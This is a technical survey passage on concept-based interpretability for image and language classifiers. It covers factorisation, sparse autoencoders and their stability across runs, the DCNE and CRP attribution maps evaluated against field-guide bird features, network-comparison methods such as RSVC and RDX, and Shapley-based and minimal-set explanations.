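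Zhang and colleagues tried 5 to 50 concepts per class on two image classifiers. Principal component analysis reproduced the networks' outputs best, non-negative factorisation came close, and clustering was worst. The ranking changed when 157 people tried to match a highlighted image region to one of five concepts. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they were right 74% of the time with factorisation, 66% with clustering and 38% with principal components. Guessing would give 20%. Factorisation clearly beat principal components in all three set-ups and clustering in only one.

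An exact factorisation may not be unique. If patches 1 and 2 were missing from the table, the directions (2, 2, 3) and (4, 3, 3) would rebuild the other two patches just as well as the stripes and crest directions do. The error would therefore give no reason to reject them, even though each is a blend of stripes and crest.

### Splitting a concept at an earlier layer

CRAFT applies the same factorisation to rectangular crops instead of segments surrounded by grey, because modern networks often see crops during training. It also selects images that the network assigns to a class, whether or not that class is correct, so that the concepts can explain mistakes. In an example from *CRAFT*, a ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". The two most influential concepts were dirt and ski pants, which often appear in pictures of people shovelling dirt or snow.

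The late layers of a classifier tend to merge different features of the same class, so a concept found there may combine several features. If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which it is strongest, records their activations at an earlier layer, and factorises those activations. The output is a small hierarchy of concepts and sub-concepts for each class. The user chooses how many concepts to extract at each step and which ones to split.

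In an odd-one-out test, non-experts were right 61% of the time for the original concepts and 67% for the sub-concepts. Machine-learning experts scored 70% and 75%, a difference that could have been chance. When participants were asked whether a crop fitted better with the sub-concept or its parent, they chose the sub-concept about three quarters of the time. Splitting concepts therefore seems to make them somewhat clearer, but it also lengthens the explanation.

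### Sparse autoencoders

ICE and CRAFT usually find a few dozen concepts at most for one class. Sparse autoencoders find thousands for the whole network, and researchers can train them on far more data. A sparse autoencoder has two layers. The first turns a list of activations into concept strengths, and the second is the dictionary, which turns the strengths back into activations:

strengths = σ(W × activations + b)

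rebuilt activations = sum over concepts k of (strength of k) × (direction of k)

Training adjusts W, b and the directions to minimise the squared error between the original and rebuilt activations. The function σ sets negative values to zero. Some versions add a penalty on the total size of the strengths to keep most of them at zero. The TopK version keeps the k largest strengths for each input and sets the rest to zero. The user chooses the dictionary's size and how many entries can be active at once.

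The dictionary usually has more entries than the layer has neurons, so it can separate concepts that share neurons. Fel and colleagues mostly used five times as many. For DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, that means 3,840 entries for 768 activations per patch. According to *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026), dictionaries range from twice to over 100 times the number of activations. The largest have more than 100,000 entries, too many for people to name, so researchers often ask a language model to describe what the inputs that activate an entry have in common.

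A sparse dictionary can still have too many active entries for a concise explanation. In one of Fel and colleagues' main comparisons, the dictionary had 2,000 entries and was 90% sparse, which leaves about 200 active for each patch. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained 27 sparse autoencoders on patches from three vision models. The nine that used a penalty instead of a fixed limit had about half of their entries active at a time. Someone who wants a short explanation still has to select a few of the active entries.

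All 27 rebuilt the activations well, accounting for at least 89% of the variance, but their entries were hard to describe. Chiaburu and colleagues had a language model write a description of each entry from captions of image patches, then use the description to predict how strongly the entry would respond to other patches. The average correlation between predicted and actual responses ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. The type with the fewest active entries did best, averaging about 0.35 across nine set-ups, compared with 0.26 for the penalty version and 0.08 for TopK. The scores may understate how meaningful the entries are, because captions leave out visual detail and the descriptions tended to be generic.

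A good description of a concept doesn't show that the network uses it, either. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the images that most activate an entry may look coherent even if the entry has no influence on the output. Sparse autoencoders reproduced the class scores best in Kumar and Ahuja's main comparison, but with only 505 entries, and it is unclear whether larger dictionaries would do as well.

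### Learning concepts that recover the output

Instead of only trying to rebuild the activations, Yeh and colleagues put the network's output into the objective. The user supplies labelled training examples divided into patches, and chooses the number of concepts m. Training then adjusts the m concept directions and the decoder, while the network stays fixed, to maximise this sum:

log-probability of the correct label, computed from the concept strengths alone
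+ λ₁ × average similarity between each concept and its nearest patches
− λ₂ × average similarity between different concepts

The log-probability replaces the completeness score, which depends on accuracy and so doesn't change smoothly during training. The term with λ₁ makes concepts coherent. A direction halfway between a group of eyes and a group of grass patches isn't very close to either, so it scores lower than a direction in the middle of one group. The number of nearest patches used for each concept is half the average number of images in a class. The term with λ₂ makes the method less likely to find the same concept twice.

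Yeh and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic images where they knew the right answer. Each image could contain any of 15 shapes, each present half the time, but the labels depended on only five of them. The researchers used five methods to find five concepts each, then showed users the ten patches nearest to each concept and had them pick the shape that the patches had in common. Twenty users took part, and eight of them judged each method.

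| Method | Average number of correct shapes, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | 5.0 |
| Principal component analysis | 3.9 |
| K-means on patches | 3.8 |
| ACE, using patches | 3.0 |
| ACE, using segments | 2.8 |

The result shows that using the output helps identify which concepts matter. K-means and principal component analysis do not use the labels, so nothing in them favours the five relevant shapes over the other ten. The test was also easier than a real case because the researchers knew to ask for exactly five concepts, and nobody would know the number for a real network.

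On photographs of 50 kinds of animal, the method started with 70 concepts for the whole network. Yeh and colleagues removed one of any two concepts whose similarity was above 0.95, which left 53. So many duplicates probably survived the λ₂ term because it averages over all pairs. Seventy concepts make 2,415 pairs, so one pair of identical concepts raises the average by only about 0.0004. Some of the remaining concepts applied to several classes. For example, a grass texture was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. A method that works on one class at a time would have to find it three times.

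Yeh and colleagues ranked the concepts using ConceptSHAP. It defines a concept's importance as the average increase in completeness when that concept is added, taken over every possible order of adding the concepts one by one. In the odd-or-even network, completeness stays at 0 until the last concept is added, when it rises to 1. With ten concepts, each is last in a tenth of the orders, so each has an importance of 0.1, although none helps on its own.

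Of the four concepts that gave a completeness of 0.97 for film reviews, one was closest to text fragments with words like "worst" and "awful", and another to fragments with "excellent" and "perfectly". A third was more mildly negative, and the fourth was mostly about the plot. Adding five fragments of the "awful" concept to the end of every review lowered the average positive score from 0.52 to 0.10, while fragments of the "excellent" concept raised it to 0.68, so the network does respond to both concepts. But classifying reviews as positive or negative is an easy case for a short explanation, because the concepts only have to account for one score going up or down.

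The method did poorly in Kumar and Ahuja's more recent comparison, though partly because their surrogate doesn't suit ConceptSHAP importances.

### Whether another run finds the same concepts

K-means, factorisation and sparse autoencoders usually start from random values. If a different random seed leads to different concepts, the explanation depends on the seed as well as the network. To check for this, researchers train twice on the same activations with different seeds, then pair up the entries of the two dictionaries so that their average cosine similarity is as high as possible. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The stripes and crest directions in the factorisation example have a similarity of 0.14.

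Fel and colleagues compared four runs of each method on DINOv2. DINOv2's activations can be negative, so they used two variants of non-negative factorisation that accept negative values. The last row shows their own method, which ties the dictionary to real activations.

| Method | Variance rebuilt | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Convex factorisation | 55.5% | 0.933 |
| Semi-non-negative factorisation | 67.4% | 0.925 |
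| Sparse autoencoder with penalty | 83.9% | 0.710 |
| Sparse autoencoder, TopK | 89.5% | 0.542 |
| Sparse autoencoder, JumpReLU | 89.9% | 0.539 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89.3% | 0.927 |

The older methods were stable but lost much of the information. The standard sparse autoencoders kept it, but their concepts changed from run to run. JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each entry, was no more stable than TopK. Fel and colleagues interpret an average similarity of about 0.5 to mean that roughly half of the concepts reappear in another run and the rest are new, but the average would be the same if every entry had a moderately similar partner.

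Counting the individual entries that reappear is more informative, though the largest such count is for a language model. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, changing only the seed. Each had 16,384 entries, with up to 64 active at once. They counted an entry as reappearing in another run if that run had an entry with a similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of entries reappeared in nearly every run, and about 10% in almost none.

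Allowing fewer active entries per input made the dictionary more stable. With 32 active, 62% of entries were stable, compared with 50% with 80 active, but reconstruction was less accurate. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar trend, with about 64% of entries stable when 64 could be active, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. A more concise description of an input may therefore also be more reproducible.

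How much the instability matters depends on which entries are affected. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable entries made little difference to GPT-2's predictions, even when they removed four times as many unstable entries as stable ones. This may not hold for images. Fel and colleagues show a case where the second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had no close match in another run, where the highest similarity was 0.58.

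Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable entries, taken together, occupy much the same subspace in every run, although the individual directions differ, so they aren't just noise. The factorisation example without patches 1 and 2 shows how this can happen, since one run could find stripes and crest while another finds the two blends, (2, 2, 3) and (4, 3, 3). Both pairs span the same plane and rebuild the data exactly. The best matching between them has an average similarity of 0.84, so a threshold of 0.7 would count both concepts as stable, despite the change in meaning. Such high similarity between different concepts is more likely with three neurons than with hundreds, where unrelated directions are usually almost perpendicular, but the example shows that closely matching directions can still represent what a person would call different concepts.

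Networks that solve physics equations have the same problem. *PhysSAE* (2026) reports an average similarity of only about 0.35 between autoencoders trained on them. Descriptions are also an unreliable way to tell which entries are real. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing, few entries were stable, but automatically written descriptions of the entries could still score highly. Training many autoencoders takes a lot of compute, so *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* tries to predict stability from a single run. Its six statistics rank a stable entry above an unstable one about 87% of the time, compared with 61% when entries are ranked by how often they are active.

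### Changing the images or the number of concepts

Fel and colleagues saw a similar loss of stability when they kept the method the same and changed 5% or 10% of the training data. The choice of images also affects methods that use labelled concepts. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues explained one scene classifier twice, using a different collection of labelled photographs each time. Of 123 neurons, 60 got very different names, including one that was named "pool table" with one collection and "horse" with the other.

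Ramaswamy and colleagues also used TCAV to find directions for 32 concepts in both collections. The two directions for the same concept were almost perpendicular, with an average similarity below 0.1, even though each detected its concept well in its own collection. The network may represent some concepts in several places, as BERT does with gender, or a direction may detect something that merely accompanies the concept in one set of photographs. The researchers recommend using images similar to those the network was trained on. They didn't test unsupervised methods, but ACE, ICE and CRAFT can only find concepts that appear in the images the user supplies, so the same advice applies.

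The concepts found can also depend on how many are requested. With principal component analysis, requesting one more concept leaves the earlier ones unchanged, but non-negative factorisation finds a new set of directions each time, as Zhang and colleagues observe. In the four-patch example, requesting one concept gives a direction of roughly (1, 0.85, 1.06), a blend of stripes and crest, and requesting two replaces it with the separate directions. Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Leask and colleagues, who found that the dictionary's entries change with its size and concluded that they are not basic units of what the network represents. A reported count such as "53 concepts" therefore partly reflects a choice about how finely to divide them.

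### Tying the dictionary to real activations

Fel and colleagues address this problem by restricting where dictionary entries can be. In an ordinary sparse autoencoder, an entry can point in any direction, including directions that no image produces. In an archetypal sparse autoencoder, every entry must be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. If the data contained only patches 1 and 2, an entry could be (1, 1, 1.5), halfway between them, but not (5, 0, 0).

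Using every activation in a large dataset would take too many weights, so Fel and colleagues first reduce the data to 32,000 cluster centres with k-means. The dictionary is then

D = WC + Λ

where C contains the centres, W the weights and Λ a small correction. Training learns W and Λ. The strict version has no correction. The relaxed version limits its size, so that entries can move slightly outside the range of the data. On DINOv2 this raised the similarity between runs from 0.54 to 0.93, with almost no loss in reconstruction.

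Part of this gain may come from how the dictionary is initialised. In the published pseudocode, each entry begins as one of the cluster centres, so runs that use the same centres start with the same dictionary. The relaxed version's entries are also more alike, with a coherence (a measure of similarity within the dictionary) of 0.97, compared with 0.73 for TopK. The dictionary may therefore contain more near-duplicates to merge.

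A stable concept can still be the wrong one. If the data contained only patches 3 and 4, the strict version would have to use those two patches as its entries, because no other weighted averages could rebuild both. Every run would return the same two blends of stripes and crest. The method can separate the two concepts only if some images show one without the other, or if the correction is large enough.

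Fel and colleagues tested whether dictionary entries correspond to real objects by making collages of four objects, such as gems, and checking whether each kind of object had its own entry. On DINOv2, accuracy was 77% for k-means, 83% for semi-non-negative factorisation, 81% for TopK and 95% for the strict archetypal version. The lower figures are worse than they look because each collection had only 9 to 20 kinds of object. If all were equally common, always answering "absent" would be right 56% to 80% of the time. The archetypal result is a real improvement, but these dictionaries had exactly one entry per kind of object. It is not yet known whether the result holds for dictionaries with thousands of entries, where the correct entries aren't known in advance.

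*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) also makes dictionaries more stable, by adding a penalty on the autoencoder's weights. Gerasimov and colleagues instead collect entries from several training runs, remove duplicates, and build a new dictionary from the entries that reappear most often. After brief further training, this dictionary rebuilt GPT-2's activations about as well as an ordinary one. Their method doesn't require entries to resemble real activations, but the user has to train several autoencoders.

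## Reducing thousands of attribution maps to ten

Kondapaneni and colleagues factorise attribution maps instead of activations. Their method, Discovering Conceptual Network Explanations (DCNE), is designed to produce a few diverse explanations that are easy to interpret. It reduces the maps for each prediction to ten, then groups the maps from many photographs of a class into a small set of features.

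### One map for each neuron

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, developed the method that produces these maps, known as CRP. It extends layer-wise relevance propagation, which takes the score for a class, such as "waxwing", and passes it backwards through the network. Each neuron divides the relevance it receives among its inputs, in proportion to what they contributed:

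relevance passed from neuron j to input i = (contribution of i to j / total input to j) × relevance of j

If an input feeds several neurons, its relevance is the sum of the relevance it receives from each. This rule conserves total relevance, so the values at every layer, down to the pixels, sum to the class score.

CRP adds a step at a chosen layer, where it sets the relevance of every neuron but one to zero before continuing the backward pass to the pixels. This gives a map for the remaining neuron. In a convolutional network, the same detector runs at every position in the image, and CRP treats all of its outputs as a single neuron.

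Suppose a waxwing score of 7 is made up of 4 from a wing-stripe neuron and 3 from a crest neuron. The stripe neuron gets three quarters of its input from pixel A and one quarter from pixel B. The crest neuron gets one third from pixel B and two thirds from pixel C. An ordinary attribution map gives the three pixels the values 3, 2 and 2. CRP gives separate maps for the stripes, (3, 1, 0), and the crest, (0, 1, 2), which show that pixel B contributes to both neurons. The maps sum to 4 and 3, the contributions of the two neurons, so the maps for a whole layer are additively complete.

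To find out what a neuron detects, Achtibat and colleagues look at the images in which it had the most relevance, rather than those in which it was most active. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, they found neurons for dots on the body, a red spot and black eyes, and the dots mattered most. In their user study, people were most accurate at judging what a network relied on when they used CRP, but they rated its explanations the least clear, perhaps because there was so much to take in. A ResNet-34 has about 8,000 maps for each photograph, too many for anyone to look at them all.

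### From 300 maps to ten

Factorising all 8,000 maps would be slow, so DCNE ranks the neurons by their total relevance, averaged over the images of a class, and keeps the top 300. For each photograph, it turns each of these neurons' maps into a row of pixel values, giving a table with 300 rows and, for images of 448 by 448 pixels, about 200,000 columns. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates every row as a mixture of the same ten component maps, which DCNE keeps. The factorisation takes about 45 seconds per photograph on a desktop processor.

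DCNE's components are pictures that a person can look at directly, unlike the directions that ICE and CRAFT find. But a map shows only where the network responded. If one neuron detects the colour of a bird's eye and another detects its shape, their maps look alike and will probably end up in the same component.

Such merging can hide useful differences between neurons. Achtibat and colleagues found four neurons in another image classifier, VGG-16, that all responded to buttons or keys. When the network classified a photograph of a remote control, the two neurons for round buttons had positive relevance, the one for keyboard keys had negative relevance, and the fourth had none. For a laptop, the pattern was almost the opposite. The neurons look redundant from their activations, but the network uses the differences between them to tell the two objects apart. Ordinary non-negative factorisation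 doesn't accept negative entries, so negative relevance, which is evidence against a class, has to be removed or altered first.

### Matching features across photographs

The ten components describe a single photograph. To describe the class, DCNE has to match components that show the same feature in different photographs, and comparing them pixel by pixel doesn't work.

Suppose one waxwing faces right and another faces left, and each image is a single row of four pixels. In the first image, the wing stripes are at pixel 1 and the crest is at pixel 4. In the second, these positions are swapped. The two stripe maps are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0. The stripe map of the first bird and the crest map of the second are identical, so a clustering algorithm would put them in the same cluster.

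DCNE removes the layout by comparing each component with the 300 neuron maps for the same photograph, which gives a list of 300 similarities. These lists can be compared across photographs because the neurons are the same for every image. For example, if neurons 1 and 2 respond to wing stripes and neuron 3 to the crest, the first three similarities are (1, 1, 0) for the stripe component and (0, 0, 1) for the crest component in both photographs, whichever way the bird is facing.

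Kondapaneni and colleagues considered two simpler tables. Clustering a table of each neuron's total relevance in each image would group similar photographs, but not the features within them. Clustering a table of the neuron maps themselves would have trouble matching features between the two birds facing opposite ways.

With 60 photographs of a species, there are 600 components to cluster. DCNE clusters them with DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points in dense regions and leaves out isolated ones. The user chooses how close neighbours must be and how many points make a cluster (five in the experiments), but not the number of clusters. The main text of *Less is More* reports at most seven clusters per class, but its appendix gives a range of four to ten.

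DCNE relies on each neuron responding to the same feature in every photograph. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so DCNE could group components that show different features.

### Comparing the maps with a field guide

To test the maps, Kondapaneni and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 to identify 200 bird species from photographs, and it reached 82% accuracy. They chose five species that people often confuse and took two to four distinguishing features for each from All About Birds, an online guide by the Cornell Lab of Ornithology.

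| Species | Network's accuracy | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Bohemian waxwing | 89.4% | white wing stripes, red feathers under the tail, grey belly |
| Cedar waxwing | 100% | yellow belly, white region under the tail |
| Song sparrow | 77.3% | reddish-brown striped head, stripes meeting on the chest, whitish moustache stripe |
| White-crowned sparrow | 100% | black-striped head, brown-striped head (juveniles), orange-pink bill, peaked head |
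| White-throated sparrow | 93.3% | black-striped head, brown-striped head (juveniles), white throat patch, yellow eye spot |

Experts supplied the features, and a hired annotator outlined every visible one in 300 photographs, 60 of each species. The researchers checked the outlines and had mistakes corrected before they tried any explanation method on the images, so they couldn't have adjusted the outlines to suit their own method. Since publication, Kondapaneni and colleagues have added ten more species.

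The score is intersection over union, which is the number of pixels in both the outline and the bright part of the map, divided by the number in either. A pixel is bright if its value is above a threshold, which the researchers set for each method and species using separate images. If an outline covers 100 pixels, the bright part of a map covers 150, and they share 75, the score is 75 / (100 + 150 − 75) ≈ 0.43. Each feature gets the score of the map that overlaps it best, and the researchers average these scores over the photographs.

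They compared DCNE with the 300 neuron maps it starts from (CRP-300), the maps of the ten most relevant neurons (CRP-10), and five methods that work on whole layers. Four of these five, Grad-CAM and its variants, weight a layer's activations by importance and enlarge the result to the size of the photograph. Their maps from late layers are coarse because each cell of a 14 by 14 grid covers 32 by 32 pixels. The fifth, FullGrad, is a gradient method that also gives a map for each layer.

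| Method | Maps per photograph | Average overlap with expert features |
|---|---|---|
| CRP-300 | 300 | highest |
| DCNE | 10 | second highest |
| FullGrad and the Grad-CAM family | one per convolutional layer | below DCNE |
| CRP-10 | 10 | well below DCNE |

Kondapaneni and colleagues plot the scores but don't list their values. The scale for the overall averages ends at 0.30, so even the best method's overlap is modest. Two regions of equal size with a score of 0.30 share a little under half of their area. The scales for single species end at 0.6 for the white-crowned sparrow and 0.3 for the song sparrow and the Bohemian waxwing.

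The ranking varied between features. DCNE did better than CRP-300 on the cedar waxwing's yellow belly and the white-crowned sparrow's brown-striped head. One of the Grad-CAM variants did better than CRP-300 on the song sparrow's moustache stripe, the white-throated sparrow's throat patch and the region under the cedar waxwing's tail.

All the methods scored poorly on that last feature, and Kondapaneni and colleagues infer that the network doesn't detect it at all. This is plausible, since the network identified every cedar waxwing in the test set and may not need the feature. But the network might instead detect the tail together with something larger, which would also lower the methods' scores. Painting over the tail and checking whether the network's waxwing score changes would be a more direct test.

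### Why the ten most relevant neurons do worse

CRP-10 and DCNE both show ten maps, so the difference between them comes from which maps they show. The ten most relevant neurons often respond to the same part of the bird. Suppose four neurons detect wing stripes, with relevances of 9, 8, 7 and 6, one detects the crest, with 5, and one detects the belly, with 4. The maps of the three most relevant neurons all show the stripes. A factorisation into three components can use one for the stripes, because the four stripe maps have the same shape and differ only in brightness, and use the other two for the crest and the belly.

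Tests with different numbers of starting maps support this explanation. When Kondapaneni and colleagues kept ten components but increased the number of starting maps from 10 to 300, the overlap improved for every species. The less relevant neurons therefore add features that the top ten miss. But factorisation minimises the squared error, so when there aren't enough components it tends to lose the faintest features, which could include a small mark that experts consider decisive.

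The researchers also tried between 3 and 250 components. For most species, the overlap with the experts' features improved up to about 25 components and then declined, probably because the factorisation began to break features into fragments. They still chose ten because it is close to seven, the number of items that the psychologist George Miller proposed in 1956 as a limit on what people can hold in mind.

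### What the overlap score leaves out

Kondapaneni and colleagues conclude that DCNE needs only one thirtieth as many explanations as CRP for slightly lower quality. This compares DCNE's ten maps with 300 selected from CRP's 8,000. Ten maps are one eight-hundredth of the full set, but the loss of quality relative to that set might also be larger. The full set would score at least as well as CRP-300, because adding maps can't lower the best overlap at a given threshold.

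A more serious problem is that expert coverage ignores the network's output. A program that cut each photograph into ten patches of similar colour, without using the network, might get a respectable score. The comparison includes no such baseline, so it's hard to tell how much of the overlap reflects what the network has learned.

The output is also hard to calculate from DCNE's maps, because the head can't take a picture of wing stripes as input. One could hide everything in the photograph outside the ten maps, but the resulting images would be unlike those the network learned from.

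The maps don't show how much each feature contributes either. Doubling a component and halving its weights leaves their product unchanged, so a component's brightness is partly arbitrary. The 300 neurons also come from many layers. Relevance that passes through a late neuron also passes through earlier ones on its way to the pixels, so the same relevance can count several times. The maps therefore lose the additive completeness that CRP has within a single layer.

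In one example, Achtibat and colleagues checked how a feature affected the network's output. Some ImageNet photographs of safes carry a watermark, and the team identified the neurons that respond to it. They set the 20 most relevant of these neurons to zero one after another and recorded the network's confidence at each step. The watermark had helped, but the network could recognise the safe without it. Deleting the neurons most similar to each of DCNE's clusters in the same way would give some evidence of whether the network relies on the features.

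Scoring only the best map also favours methods with many maps. If each map had a 1% chance of matching a feature well by accident, ten independent maps would produce at least one such match about 10% of the time, and 300 would do so about 95% of the time. Kondapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that more maps would most likely raise the score, but say they aim to balance coverage and length. This is a fair answer, because the bias works against DCNE. It still came close to a method with thirty times as many maps and beat the layer-based methods, which also had more maps.

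But the score is calculated as if someone already knew which map to look at. A species has at most four features in this dataset, so at least six of the ten maps don't affect a photograph's score. Some of them are unhelpful, and Kondapaneni and colleagues note that DCNE's maps sometimes strongly highlight the background. A reader without the field guide has to decide which of the ten to trust.

The researchers defend using experts' features as the standard by arguing that most evaluations rely on people who don't know the subject, while a guide by ornithologists gives a repeatable test for a specialised task. They also say that an explanation should match the visual features people use so that people can interpret it, but accept that a network may not use those features. These two points are hard to reconcile, because a faithful explanation gets a low score when a network relies on something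 no expert would, which is when a user most needs the explanation. The score is better understood as a measure of plausibility. It can also show whether a network has learned some of the same features as experts, which was part of the study's purpose.

### Features that the network splits or merges

A map can have a low overlap score even when the network uses the right pixels. The guide treats the Bohemian waxwing's two white wing stripes as one feature, but DCNE gives each stripe its own map. If each stripe covers 50 pixels and each map fits its stripe perfectly, each map scores only 50 / 100 = 0.5 against the whole feature, although the two maps together match it perfectly.

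The opposite happens with the white-crowned sparrow, whose orange bill and black-striped crown appear together in one cluster. If the bill covers 20 pixels and the crown 80, a map that fits both perfectly scores 0.2 for the bill and 0.8 for the crown. A low score can therefore mean that the network doesn't use a feature, splits it or merges it with another. Scoring combinations of maps would solve splitting but not merging, and would favour large sets even more.

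It isn't always clear whether the network or the factorisation is responsible for splitting or merging features. Kondapaneni and colleagues suggest that the factorisation may do so, which could explain why DCNE sometimes outperforms the maps it is made from. Running the factorisation with 5 and 20 components and checking whether the bill and crown stay together would help show which is responsible.

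For each species, one or two clusters aligned well with the outlined features, including the Bohemian waxwing's wing stripes, the cedar waxwing's yellow belly and the white-throated sparrow's head stripes. Some of the other clusters matched features that the guide describes but nobody had outlined, such as the white-throated sparrow's two white wingbars, and some were hard to interpret.

One unmatched cluster for the cedar waxwing corresponds to a passage about birds perching at the tips of thin branches to reach fruit. Kondapaneni and colleagues count this as a sensible feature. But a network that relies on branches might fail to recognise a waxwing on a fence, and many other birds perch on branches. A matching description is also easy to find when someone searches a guide after seeing the cluster.

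### From explaining one network to comparing two

Kondapaneni's doctoral thesis, *Aligning and Comparing Vision Representations to Improve Understanding and Performance* (2025), lists DCNE as a publication but has chapters on two later methods, which compare networks. In a comparison, the thing to explain is why the networks behave differently.

*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) introduced RSVC, the earlier of the two. RSVC goes back to factorising activations, using CRAFT's procedure to find ten concepts per class in each network. To check whether network B also represents one of network A's concepts, RSVC fits a linear formula that predicts the concept's strength in each image patch from B's activations. The similarity is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

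One test of RSVC used two networks with a known difference. Both were trained on bird photographs, some with a small pink square pasted on them. In network A's training data, the square appeared on 70% of the common eiders, so it helped to identify that species. In network B's, it appeared on half of the photographs of every species, so it was useless for identification. RSVC found a pink-square concept in A whose similarity to anything in B was close to zero. Two of A's other concepts had high similarity to concepts in B, as expected.

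RSVC also tests how a concept's prediction error affects the output. It replaces the concept's strengths in network A with those predicted from network B, rebuilds A's activations and passes them to A's head. In the toy bird classifier, replacing a strength of 1 for wing stripes with a prediction of 0.2 would lower the waxwing score by 3.2, while the same change to the grey belly would lower it by only 0.8. In the real networks, replacing poorly predicted concepts also changed the class scores when those concepts were important to the network, and had no effect otherwise.

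This is a better test of whether a concept matters than overlap with a field guide. But it doesn't show that the ten concepts are enough, because it uses activations rebuilt from those same concepts as the baseline, not the original network. Kondapaneni and colleagues note that reconstruction error varied between networks, which may have affected the similarities.

Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Difference Explanations*, then found a weakness in the usual way of displaying concepts. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s, and compared an early version (94% accuracy) with the final one (98%). Non-negative factorisation produced nearly the same three concepts for both. The example images for a concept are those in which it is strongest, and these tend to be the easy cases. The two versions differed on ambiguous digits, where the concepts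 were weaker, so the examples didn't show the difference. DCNE may have the same weakness, because it illustrates each cluster with the five maps nearest to the centre.

Their alternative, RDX, looks for groups of images that one network treats as similar and the other doesn't. For each image, it ranks all the others by distance in each network, then compares the ranks:

difference = tanh(γ × (rank in A − rank in B) / smaller of the two ranks)

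The division gives priority to close neighbours. If an image is the nearest neighbour in A but only the 101st in B, the ratio is −100. If it is 500th in A and 600th in B, the ranks also differ by 100, but the ratio is only −0.2. Tanh limits the result to between −1 and 1, and γ sets how quickly it approaches those limits. RDX then clusters the images that are much closer in A than in B, and shows a small grid of images from each cluster.

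In RDX the grid of images is the concept, so the viewer isn't missing any weaker examples. Kondapaneni and colleagues score a grid by how often two of its images are closer together in A than in B. Like the overlap with expert features, this score doesn't depend on the networks' outputs.

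## Searching for the smallest set that preserves a prediction

The simplest way to shorten an explanation is to score every concept's importance and keep the top few. Yeh and colleagues calculate ConceptSHAP, their average of how much a concept adds to completeness, as

importance of i = sum over sets S without i of [|S|! × (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × [η(S with i) − η(S)]

Here m is the number of concepts, |S| is the number in S, and η is the completeness score. The factorial weight is the share of all orderings in which the concepts in S come first and i comes next.

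This is the Shapley value from game theory, the only formula that meets these four conditions. The importances sum to the completeness of the full set. Two concepts that could replace each other in any set get the same importance. A concept that never raises completeness gets zero. If a completeness score is a weighted average of several others, each concept's importance is the same weighted average of its importances under those scores. Yeh and colleagues can therefore calculate importances for each class and combine them into importances for the whole network.

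A ranking by importance can still keep redundant concepts. Suppose a method finds the crest and also finds the wing stripes twice, as two nearly identical directions. Either stripe direction gives a completeness of 0.6, adding the other changes nothing, and the crest adds 0.2 to any set. A stripe direction contributes 0.6 if it is added before the other and nothing if it is added after, so each has an importance of 0.3, compared with 0.2 for the crest. The top two concepts are therefore the two stripe directions, with a completeness of 0.6, although one stripe direction and the crest would give 0.8. With four stripe directions, each would have an importance of 0.15, and a short list might leave out the stripes altogether.

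Yeh and colleagues' separate rule for near-duplicates removes directions that are almost the same, but it does not remove distinct concepts that carry the same information, such as berries and the twigs they grow on.

A concept's importance in this sense also differs from the strength of its effect. In the film-review classifier, adding fragments of the milder negative concept lowered the average positive score only to 0.36, a much smaller drop than the "awful" concept caused. But the milder concept had higher ConceptSHAP importance, 0.31 compared with 0.28. Yeh and colleagues suggest that it helps explain weakly negative reviews, which the other concepts don't.

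A ranking of concepts by importance leaves out how they combine, as the toy bird classifier shows. For the photograph with all four concepts, we replace completeness with a score of 1 if a set preserves the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. The importances are then 10/24 for the wing stripes, 6/24 each for the crest and the berries, and 2/24 for the belly. The top three concepts are sufficient, and would remain so if either the crest or the berries were removed. The four numbers don't show this, or that the belly matters only when the stripes are missing.

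### Two kinds of minimal set

An alternative is to look for the minimal sets themselves. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) distinguish two kinds of minimal set. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can be changed to alter the prediction while the others stay fixed. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that other papers call the abductive kind a sufficient reason or a prime implicant.

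For concepts, which are either kept or removed, the abductive explanations are the minimal sets that preserve the prediction, and the contrastive ones are the minimal sets whose removal changes it. The toy photograph scores 10 and needs 6 to be a waxwing. It has three abductive and four contrastive explanations:

| Set | Score if we keep only this set | Score if we remove only this set | Kind of explanation |
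|---|---|---|---|
| stripes, crest | 7 | 3 | both |
| stripes, berries | 6 | 4 | both |
| stripes, belly | 5 | 5 | contrastive |
| crest, berries | 5 | 5 | contrastive |
| crest, berries, belly | 6 | 4 | abductive |

Removing the crest, berries and belly also changes the prediction, but that set isn't a contrastive explanation because removing the crest and berries is enough.

The prediction therefore has several minimal sets of different sizes, and anyone who presents a single explanation has chosen among them. A reader who sees only "stripes and crest" could wrongly conclude that the berries don't matter.

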